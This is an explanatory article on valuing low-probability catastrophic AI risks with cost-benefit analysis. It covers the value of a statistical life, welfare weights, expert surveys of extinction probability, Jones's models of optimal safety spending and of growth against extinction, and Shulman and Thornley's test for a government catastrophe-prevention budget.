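# Valuing Low-Probability Catastrophic AI Risks and Choosing Welfare Weights

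## Cost-benefit analysis, social welfare functions and welfare weights

Cost-benefit analysis compares the gains from a decision with its costs by expressing both in one unit, usually money. Governments use it to judge road schemes, air-quality rules and car safety standards. Non-market outcomes, which people value but which have no market price, are hard to express this way. They include survival, health, freedom and satisfaction with life. Economists have recently applied the method to artificial intelligence (AI), which might kill a large part of humanity. Specialists' estimates of the chance of this range from near zero to more than half.

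How much a society should spend to reduce a catastrophic AI risk depends on facts, such as how likely the catastrophe is and how much the spending would reduce its probability. It also depends on how an analyst adds up gains and losses across people who differ in income, health and age. Two analysts who agree on every fact can still reach opposite conclusions if one counts every dollar equally and the other gives more weight to a poor person's dollar.

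### The value of a statistical life

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for a stated benefit. In an example from the newsletter Platypus Economics, each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them, without knowing whose. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It can also be calculated for one person by dividing the $100 by the 1/100,000 reduction in risk. American government agencies use a VSL of about that size.

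The $100 in the example buys each person a small reduction in the risk of death, and does not put a price on a named person's life. The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for risk reductions that small. At the same rate, removing a 1 in 10 risk of death would cost each person $1 million, which most people do not have. The restriction to small changes hardly matters for ordinary safety rules, but it matters a good deal for AI because some of the risks that experts name are not small.

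Airbags easily pass a cost-benefit test. They cost American car buyers about $6 billion a year and prevent roughly 5,000 deaths, or $1.2 million for each death prevented. Valuing each prevented death at $10 million puts the annual benefit at $50 billion. The growth economist Chad Jones has applied the same method to AI and concluded that spending on AI safety should be far higher than it is.

A little algebra shows what lies inside the number. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, use a model with a single period. A person with wealth c survives with probability p. Wellbeing, or utility, is u(c) if the person lives and v(c) if the person dies, where v stands for the worth of leaving money to others. Expected utility is then p·u(c) + (1 − p)·v(c). A slightly higher chance of survival adds u(c) − v(c) for each unit of probability. Each dollar paid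 for it takes away p·u′(c) + (1 − p)·v′(c), where the dash marks a slope, the change in utility from one more dollar. The person's willingness to pay is the amount at which gain and loss balance, which gives

VSL = [u(c) − v(c)] / [p·u′(c) + (1 − p)·v′(c)].

The numerator of the value of a statistical life (VSL) is what survival is worth to the person, and the denominator is what an extra dollar is worth to them. The VSL rises with wealth because a richer person has more to lose by dying and gains less from an extra dollar. It also rises with the danger a person already faces, since money is usually less useful to someone who is less likely to live to spend it. Agencies nearly always apply one figure to everybody.

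### Compensation or social welfare

Adler and colleagues describe two traditions for adding up individuals' willingness to pay. American practice is based on the Kaldor-Hicks compensation test, which a project passes if those who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. The winners do not have to make the payment. To apply the test, the analyst adds up everyone's gains and losses in unweighted dollars and checks that the total is positive.

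Suppose a measure is worth $1,000 to someone who earns $120,000 and costs $900 to someone who earns $30,000. The net benefit is $100, so the measure passes a cost-benefit test. Both people would be better off if the richer one then paid the poorer one $950, but without a payment the poorer person loses $900. When the loss is death, compensation can only be paid beforehand, to people who still face only a risk of dying.

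In *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson see merit in adding up people's willingness to pay without weights. This method lets each person judge what is good for them, puts very different effects on one scale, and is familiar to analysts. But they object that willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so wealthy people's preferences count for more, and that a plain sum ignores who gets what. Adler and colleagues point out that, as a matter of logic, such sums can leave some policies unranked, or rank them in a circle, unless the analyst measures every person's gain from one fixed baseline.

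The other tradition, more influential in Britain and the rest of Europe, starts from a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's wellbeing into one ranking of outcomes. A general version is

W = Σ g(u(c, h)).

Here c is a person's consumption, which analysts usually approximate by income, and h stands for non-market outcomes such as health and length of life. The function u converts the two into a level of wellbeing, g converts that level into a contribution to social welfare, and Σ adds up the contributions of everyone in the population. Utilitarians use a straight line for g, so a unit of wellbeing counts the same whoever receives it. Prioritarians use a g that rises but flattens out, so a unit counts for more when it goes to someone badly off.

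None of this works unless one person's u can stand beside another's. Ferranna and colleagues sort the available measures into indices of objective goods, people's own reports of how satisfied they are, and scores that analysts build from people's preferences. They choose a preference score, mainly for practical reasons:

u = h · (c^(1−η) − s^(1−η)) / (1 − η).

Here s is a subsistence income, at which a person would be indifferent between living and dying. They set it at $1 a day. Health runs from 0, which is no better than death, to 1. Because health multiplies the income term, better health adds more wellbeing to a rich life than to a poor one. They cite evidence for this but acknowledge contrary evidence from other studies.

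### Two slopes in one weight

A person's welfare weight is the amount by which social welfare, W, rises when that person receives one more dollar. By the chain rule, it equals the slope of g multiplied by the slope of u with respect to c. The slope of u measures how much wellbeing the dollar buys, and it falls as income rises, at a rate set by η, the elasticity of marginal utility. The slope of g measures how much that wellbeing adds to social welfare, and it falls as wellbeing rises, at a rate set by α, the degree of inequality aversion over wellbeing.

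Take the utilitarian case first, where g drops out. The slope of u is proportional to c^(−η) for people in equal health. Dividing a person's slope by the slope at average income gives

weight = (average income / own income)^η.

With average income at $60,000 and η at 1.5, a dollar has a weight of 2.83 for someone with an income of $30,000 and 0.35 for someone with an income of $120,000. Under these weights, the measure that passed the compensation test fails, because the rich person's $1,000 gain counts as $354 and the poorer person's $900 loss counts as $2,546. Ferranna and colleagues divide by median income instead of average income, which rescales every weight but does not change their ratios.

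Economists have estimated η from surveys of wellbeing and from people's choices. Most results for rich countries fall between 1 and 2, as do the official American and British values. An estimate from schooling decisions in rural Mexico was 1.6. Ferranna and colleagues use 1.5. They treat α as an ethical choice, since it can't be determined by such measurements. They use Anthony Atkinson's form of g, u^(1−α)/(1−α), whose slope is u^(−α). If one person's lifetime wellbeing is half another's, an extra unit of wellbeing counts twice as much for the worse-off person when α is 1 and four times as much when α is 2. When α is 0, the function is utilitarian.

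People confuse η and α because both reduce the weight on a rich person's dollar, and anyone who looks only at dollars cannot tell them apart. If we ignore subsistence, a utilitarian who sets η at 1 and a prioritarian who sets η at one half and α at 1 both weight a dollar in inverse proportion to income among people in full health. But they value health differently. Given the u above, the utilitarian values an extra unit of health more when it goes to a rich person, because health multiplies wellbeing that is already higher, while the prioritarian values it the same at every income. Economists add to the confusion by calling η itself a measure of inequality aversion.

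How much α changes the weights depends on the country. Ferranna and colleagues computed the weights below for middle-aged people in each fifth of the income distribution, with η set to 1.5.

| Income fifth | Rich country, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Poor country, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 14.2 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
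| Middle | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Fourth | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Richest | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the rich country, α makes little difference because wellbeing, u, levels off at a low income when η is above 1 and subsistence is $1 a day. The poorest fifth there live on about $20,000 a year each. On the paper's inputs, a year in good health at that income contains about 95% as much wellbeing as one at the middle income, so there is little inequality of wellbeing for α to act on. In the poor country, the figure is about half. Readers who find the 95% implausible disagree with the measure of wellbeing, and raising α would be a poor way to address that.

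Under risk, a prioritarian must also choose whether to apply g to each person's expected wellbeing (the ex ante method) or to each person's actual wellbeing in each outcome and then take the expected value (the ex post method). Suppose one of two people will die, survival is worth 4 and death 0, and g is the square root. If a coin decides who dies, each person has an expected wellbeing of 2, and the ex ante total is 2.83. If everyone knows in advance who will die, the ex ante total is 2. The ex post total is 2 in both cases, so sharing the risk raises the total only under the ex ante method. For a utilitarian, the two methods always give the same total.

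### What counts as an AI catastrophe, and how likely it is

Welfare weights determine how to count a loss, but a cost-benefit analysis also needs the probability of that loss. Definitions of the event differ so much that the headline percentages are hard to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about events of two sizes. The smaller is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability of this at 62%, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong record of accuracy) at 70% and the general public at 35%. The larger is a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which would be over 800 million people today.

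Experts' probabilities for the larger event depend heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, the median expert gives 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more alarming percentages than these, but the two sets of experts may disagree much less than the percentages suggest, because the study defines catastrophe broadly. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, and under business as usual they gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, or, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports,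 civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. At a VSL of $10 million, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the million-death threshold.

The best-known surveys of extinction risk from AI are a series by the research group AI Impacts, which asks AI researchers for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no date. In the 2023 round, the median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). In the same round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance (Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

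AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio, gives a median of 10%, double the previous round's, and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and the survey team thinks people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. The gap between median and mean matters for cost-benefit analysis because an analyst who treats every answer as equally credible should use the mean, which is nearly twice as high. The question's wording also matters because disempowerment need not kill anyone, and a VSL values only deaths.

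IDM reports a lower figure from an earlier forecasting tournament, which put the probability of extinction from AI this century near 3%. Kauk notes that superforecasters and domain experts have differed on such questions by a factor of about ten. Kauk also put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10% with little spread, but thinks the models probably agree because they repeat what humans have published, including expert polls.

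Some researchers deny that the probability is low. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, as giving a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put extinction at about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These are personal statements made under different assumptions, so they can't be averaged with survey results.

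A cost-benefit analysis needs an estimate of how much a given sum of money would change the probability, and none of these experts were estimating that. The level of risk still matters, because a programme that removes a tenth of the risk removes 0.2 percentage points if the risk is 2% and 5 points if it is 50%. The programme is worth 25 times as much in the second case, provided that the VSL still holds for a change as large as 5 points.

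## Pricing AI extinction risk with the value of a statistical life

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) used a standard economic model to estimate what share of GDP should be spent each year on making AI safer, given a guess at how much the spending would lower the risk. The share was at least 1% in most of the cases he tried, even assuming that people care nothing for future generations.

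Jones opens with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans stayed at home, and the economy lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so similar spending to reduce it looks reasonable. Jones uses the comparison to motivate the question and does not claim that 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% figure reflects deaths that occurred despite the precautions, so it does not measure how much the lost output reduced mortality.

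The VSL gives a second way to price extinction risk. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of income a year. This would be the right amount to spend only if it removed the whole risk, so Jones needs a model in which spending can remove just part of it.

### A product of three factors

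One representative person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on AI safety, x. At the end of a period of T years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V.

V is the wellbeing contained in the rest of a normal life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much wellbeing now as it adds in expected future life:

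u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c · u′(c) gives safety spending as a ratio to consumption:

x / c = ε · δ(x) · L.

The first factor, ε, is the effectiveness of spending, or the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself. The third, L, is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so a VSL of $10 million makes L about 180.

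Jones then uses figures that he regards as low. He assumes that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level, and that the risk is 1% over two decades. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which he interprets as a case for spending at least 1.8% of GDP. A tenfold error in any of the three numbers produces a tenfold error in the result. A large literature supports the value of life, and expert surveys support the risk estimate, but the 0.01 is only Jones's judgement.

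### What the model gives

To go beyond a lower bound, Jones has to say how the risk responds to every level of spending. He assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−kx), with k = −T · ln(1 − ξ).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of it that unlimited money could remove. ξ is the fraction of that removable part that would be eliminated if society spent one year's GDP. At baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, T is 10 years, and η, the elasticity of marginal utility, is 2. A 40-year-old with 40 years left to live will have only 30 left when the risk arrives, so Jones scales the value of life down to $7.5 million. After discounting, this value equals about 120 years of consumption.

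With income set to 1, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year over the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Case | Spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk, % |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
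| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Making spending more effective does not always justify more of it. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, society can get most of the possible risk reduction for less money. The last row gives weight to a future population the size of today's. This triples V, because each newborn life is valued at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old.

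The baseline is almost nine times the lower bound of 1.8% because it treats spending as more effective. In the baseline solution, 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.275% of its level, instead of 0.01%. A person would pay about $1,000 with the lower figure and about $14,000 at the baseline. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of conference slides by Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts two question marks over the 0.275% figure.

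Jones also solved the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged evenly from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove from none to all, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the risk arrives from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When the maximum initial risk was raised to 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs in which it was zero fell to 12.8%.

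These percentages reflect the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has evidence that the true values are equally likely to lie anywhere within them. The 8.1% figure averages the answers of 10 million hypothetical planners who each know the true values. A real government must choose one budget without knowing them, so the average is not quite a recommendation.

The figures above come from the March 2025 version of the paper. It has since become the last chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The chapter's abstract keeps the headline numbers but places the risk in the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade. Jones wrote the paper as a Stanford professor. According to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, a 2026 notice from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he has gone on leave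 to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic. He also co-leads a Federal Reserve advisory group on productivity and jobs.

### When the best budget is zero

A third of the simulations end at zero because in Jones's formula even the first dollar buys only a limited amount of safety. If that amount is worth less than a dollar, later dollars are worth less still, and the best budget is nothing. For modest values of ξ, Jones reduces the test to a short rule. Spend nothing if

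ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1,

where willingness to pay is what it would be worth to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline, half of a 1% risk is removable and life is worth 120 years of consumption, so willingness to pay is 0.6 of a year's GDP. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero. Making the removable share or the effectiveness of spending five times smaller also takes the product below 1.

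With the other baseline values unchanged, the cutoff is a risk of about 0.33% under the short rule and about 0.24% with the exact logarithm in the formula for k. A small risk can therefore justify no spending at all, so the model avoids the implication that critics of extinction arguments often fear, that any risk of a large enough disaster justifies some spending.

This cutoff comes from the exponential curve. On that curve, spending 1% of GDP every year for a decade lowers the risk only from 1% to about 0.97%, and the first dollars reduce risk at nearly the same low rate as later ones. On another curve, the first dollars could be far more effective, for example if a few cheap precautions remained unfunded. The three-factor product behaves this way when ε stays fixed. A risk of 0.1% then gives 0.01 × 0.1% × 180, or 0.18% of GDP, and any risk above zero justifies some spending. Jones offers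 no evidence favouring either curve.

The cutoff has a more serious problem, which also affects the headline results. In slides from August 2025, Jones restates the baseline assumption that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person. A year's GDP is about $86,000 per person, more than three times as much. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP in total.

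The mismatch seems to come from the units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of giving up x for only one year, although the spending lasts T years. The paper's introduction avoids this by spreading the $100,000 over 10 or 20 years. If the person pays in all ten years, the benefit must be ten times as large to justify the same annual spending, so each baseline result applies to a risk ten times as high. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year then corresponds to a risk of 10%, and 8.3% to a risk of 5%, while the cutoff rises from about 0.24% to about 2.4%. With payments spread over a decade, the lower bound falls from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%.

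On this accounting, Jones's cautious 1% risk no longer supports the spending he derives from it, unless spending reduces the risk more effectively than he assumes. Risks of 5% and 10% would support it. Those are the medians in the last two AI Impacts surveys, which covered disempowerment as well as extinction. The simulated averages for risks of up to 2% would fall substantially.

### A test for a government budget

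Jones looks for the best level of spending. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley take on the easier task of checking whether one package of measures that the United States government could fund over a decade is worth more to Americans than it costs.

Shulman and Thornley take their risk figures mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next hundred years, he estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one of them occurring is at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. Since the world will have fewer than 9 billion people, each American's chance of dying in such an event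 is at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or about 1% over the decade. They estimate that this is ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

The measures on their list would cost $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Most of the money would go to biosecurity, with $176 billion for ten years of the Biden administration's proposed biodefence spending and $122 billion for a network that monitors wastewater and waterways for new pathogens. Nuclear measures and AI safety research and governance would each get up to $10 billion, about 3% of the total.

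Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
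- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and each year's delay takes off 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, exceeds the cost on its own. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which puts benefits at over five times the cost. If the calculation also uses the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, benefits are over 20 times the cost.

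The benefit is much closer to the cost when life is valued in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a measure health economists often use. One QALY is a year of life in full health. At $100,000 per QALY, Shulman and Thornley estimate a benefit of $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers often cite, the benefit would be half as large and the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test on the cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley reject the lower threshold because nobody has updated it for inflation or growth since the mid-1990s.

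These calculations count only American lives, although the measures would protect people everywhere. Including foreign lives would strengthen the case, and Shulman and Thornley see an opportunity for governments to share costs. On the cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced risk by the same 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but might be worthwhile for a group of countries. The package would be poor value for a small country acting alone, because a country with a fifth of the American population and the same VSL would pay the full price for a fifth of the benefit.

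Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations as much for political as for ethical reasons. Many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future people never existed. Accepting that premise could justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, a policy they think no democratic government could sustain. They would count future people only to the extent that living citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans were willing to give $5 each per year, the resulting $1.65 billion a year could fund refuges where survivors might rebuild civilisation.

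#### The last dollar

A package can pass this test even if part of it isn't worth funding. Suppose the first $200 billion lowered the risk by 0.08 percentage points and the second $200 billion by only 0.02. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the first reduction would be worth $517 billion and the second $129 billion. The package as a whole would pass, but the government would do better to spend only the first $200 billion. The average result therefore doesn't determine how large the budget should be.

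The chapter contains a reason to expect this pattern. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes into the population and a 10% chance that it then ends civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. If safer laboratories halve the first probability and early detection halves the second, either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever is added second removes only a quarter of a point.

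One possible reply is that the main calculation uses assumptions unfavorable to the package. It rounds the cost up by a quarter, assumes the government pays everything at the start, uses the lowest VSL and the highest discount rate, and excludes every catastrophe that kills fewer than 5 billion people. Under more ordinary assumptions, each measure might well pass on its own. This is plausible, but showing it would require an estimate for each measure, and Shulman and Thornley give only a single estimate for the whole list.

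Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad seem to happen about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the listed pandemic measures cost. This argument doesn't rely on a guess about extinction, and it applies to most of the package's spending.

AI has no such record, so spending $10 billion on AI risk would have to be justified solely by its effect on the chance of catastrophe. Using the same cautious figures, the spending breaks even if it reduces the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by only about 1 in 65,000.

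### From small risks to everyone's death

In surveys that measure the VSL, people typically value changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers each American's risk by about 5 in 10,000, which is not far above that. Jones's baseline programme lowers it by 33 in 10,000, and the $100,000 in his introduction is the price of removing a risk of 100 in 10,000.

Jones's full solution accounts for the fact that someone who gives up a sixth of their income values the next dollar more highly, so life is worth fewer dollars to them. A simplified formula that ignores this effect, and also replaces the exponential curve with a straight line, gives spending of 40% of GDP, compared with 15.8% in the full solution. The $100,000 figure also ignores this effect and is best read as an upper limit. For risks of 10% or more, which some AI researchers consider realistic, no one has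 measured what people would pay, so the answer depends on the shape the economist assumes for the utility function u.

Using the VSL to price extinction also requires extrapolating from one person's death to everyone's. Chevalier's (2025) *Existential AI risk*, the comment published alongside Jones's chapter, points out that Jones has to treat the loss of all human life as the sum of the individual losses. Lashkari questions the same assumption. The sum might be too low because, in the VSL formula of Adler and colleagues, people will pay less to survive if they value the money they would leave to others, and extinction leaves no heirs. It might also be too high if people feel that a risk shared with everyone is less bad than one they face alone.

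To see what governments pay to reduce catastrophic risks, Chevalier looks at asteroids, which also threaten whole populations. She estimates that before NASA began working seriously on deflection in 2015, the yearly chance of an impact fatal to all or a large part of the United States was about 2.4 in a million. She guesses that the programme has halved that risk. Over ten years, this lowers the risk of death for each of 340 million people by 12 in a million, preventing about 4,000 expected deaths at a cost of about $3 billion. The implied value of an American life is about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

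The estimate is rough because it assumes that each dollar achieved as much as the last, and because NASA may have got more for its money than Congress expected. Even so, these uncertainties can't easily account for a tenfold gap, particularly as Chevalier counts only ten years of benefit from a reduction she describes as permanent. It is less clear what the gap means. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought the agency should not do it. The low spending is therefore weak evidence that people care little about extinction. Chevalier suggests that the public may be unable to judge whether a government is spending enough against a very unlikely disaster.

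She also suspects that countries rely on others to reduce these risks. A country can give a vaccine to its own citizens first, but deflecting an asteroid or making AI safer protects everyone. If the United States restrained its own AI companies, other countries might take more risks to catch up. Jones makes a similar point about AI companies in an interview with Gilson (2026). Each company can tell itself that the race will go on whatever it does, and that it is safer than its rivals. His model omits this competition because one person decides for everybody.

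That single person also has an average income and is about 40 years old. A budget of 15.8% of GDP could come from a flat tax, a tax on the rich or cuts to public services, and the model cannot account for how differently these would harm poor people. It also leaves out the value of preventing the non-fatal outcomes Lashkari lists that some would call existential catastrophes, such as mass unemployment, a lasting concentration of economic and political power, or the loss of the fulfilment people find in work.

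### What the money would buy

The two analyses differ most on effectiveness. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, reduces risk by a quarter of a percentage point, or roughly $124 trillion per point. Shulman and Thornley's package reduces risk by a tenth of a point for $400 billion, or $4 trillion per point. The estimates cover different risks, and there may well be cheap measures against pandemics but not against dangerous AI. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a full point of risk is worth about $34 trillion to Americans, which is far less than the cost under Jones's guess about effectiveness and far more than the cost under Shulman and Thornley's. The two costs differ by a factor of about thirty, too much for any plausible adjustment to the VSL to offset.

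Neither guess is well supported. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. Jones doesn't derive his figure, but tries a wide range instead. Lashkari adds that a planner might not want to rely on a single probability, and might choose the policy that does best under the worst believable one. It is unclear whether that would raise or lower safety spending, because the planner could be pessimistic about the risk, which favors spending more, or about whether the spending works, which favors spending less.

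It is also uncertain what the spending would consist of. In the Covid case, people clearly gave up work, travel and company. Jones's model assumes that society can buy safety without changing how AI develops, but Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would change it. In *I think we will be ok*, a report from the conference where Jones presented the paper, the economist Gans says the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. He does not expect that to happen, because the technology is too valuable.

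Jones ended his August 2025 slides with a lower figure, a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, which he called "straightforward to justify". That spending would be straightforward to justify if it funded research that lowers the risk at roughly Shulman and Thornley's price. If Gans is right, the real sacrifice for safety is the growth and medical advances that slower technology would delay, which Jones had already weighed against extinction in a separate 2024 model.

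## Faster growth against a risk of extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, weighs growth against extinction in a model with no safety budget. A planner who wants to maximize the expected total of human wellbeing decides only how long to use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. The numbers below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023).

### How long to run the AI

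While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and each year brings a probability δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity is still alive with probability e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors consume c for ever. Expected welfare is

e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

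N is the number of people and ρ is the yearly discount rate on future wellbeing. Both multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best T. The planner should stop when one more year of risk costs as much as one more year of growth brings in:

δ · u(c) = g · c · u′(c).

Dividing both sides by δ · c · u′(c) gives

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c)).

v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at 6 for the average American today. He spreads a value of a statistical life of $10 million over 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year, and divides that by annual consumption of about $40,000. His later paper puts annual consumption at $56,000.

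He assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, and tries yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, which he says are made up. At a 1% risk, running the AI for another year gives the average person a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption. That expected loss equals 6% of a year's consumption, while the growth is worth 10%, so the planner switches the AI on. At a 2% risk, the expected loss rises to 12% and the planner never starts it. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year, whatever the value of η.

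Once the AI is running, people get richer and a year of life becomes worth more consumption to them. At a 1% yearly risk the planner stops when v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on η. Jones uses

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η), or ū + log c when η = 1.

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. If we measure consumption in multiples of today's, log utility gives v = ū + log c, so ū must be 6. For v to reach 10, log c must reach 4, so people must consume 55 times as much as now. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. (The retelling in Platypus Economics gives a 45-fold increase because it compounds growth once a year.) American GDP per head has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

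With η at 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

| η | Consumption when the AI stops, as a multiple of today's | Years of use | Total risk of extinction, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40.0 | 33 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2 |

Jones points out that rich and poor people would choose differently. If η is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the average, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person would want to start the AI at any yearly risk below 4%, and the richer person only at a risk below about 0.8%.

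### A ceiling on utility

When η is above 1, the term c^(1−η)/(1−η) is negative and approaches zero as consumption rises, so utility is bounded above by ū. With η at 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, no matter how rich people become. Log utility is unbounded, so enough growth can make up for any chance of death short of certainty.

Jones's second model takes this to the extreme. The planner chooses once, between adopting AI for good and never adopting it. If adopted, the AI kills everyone immediately with some probability, and otherwise consumption grows faster for ever. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The highest risk worth taking is

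δ* = 1 − U₀/U_AI,

where U₀ is total welfare without AI and U_AI is total welfare if the AI turns out to be safe.

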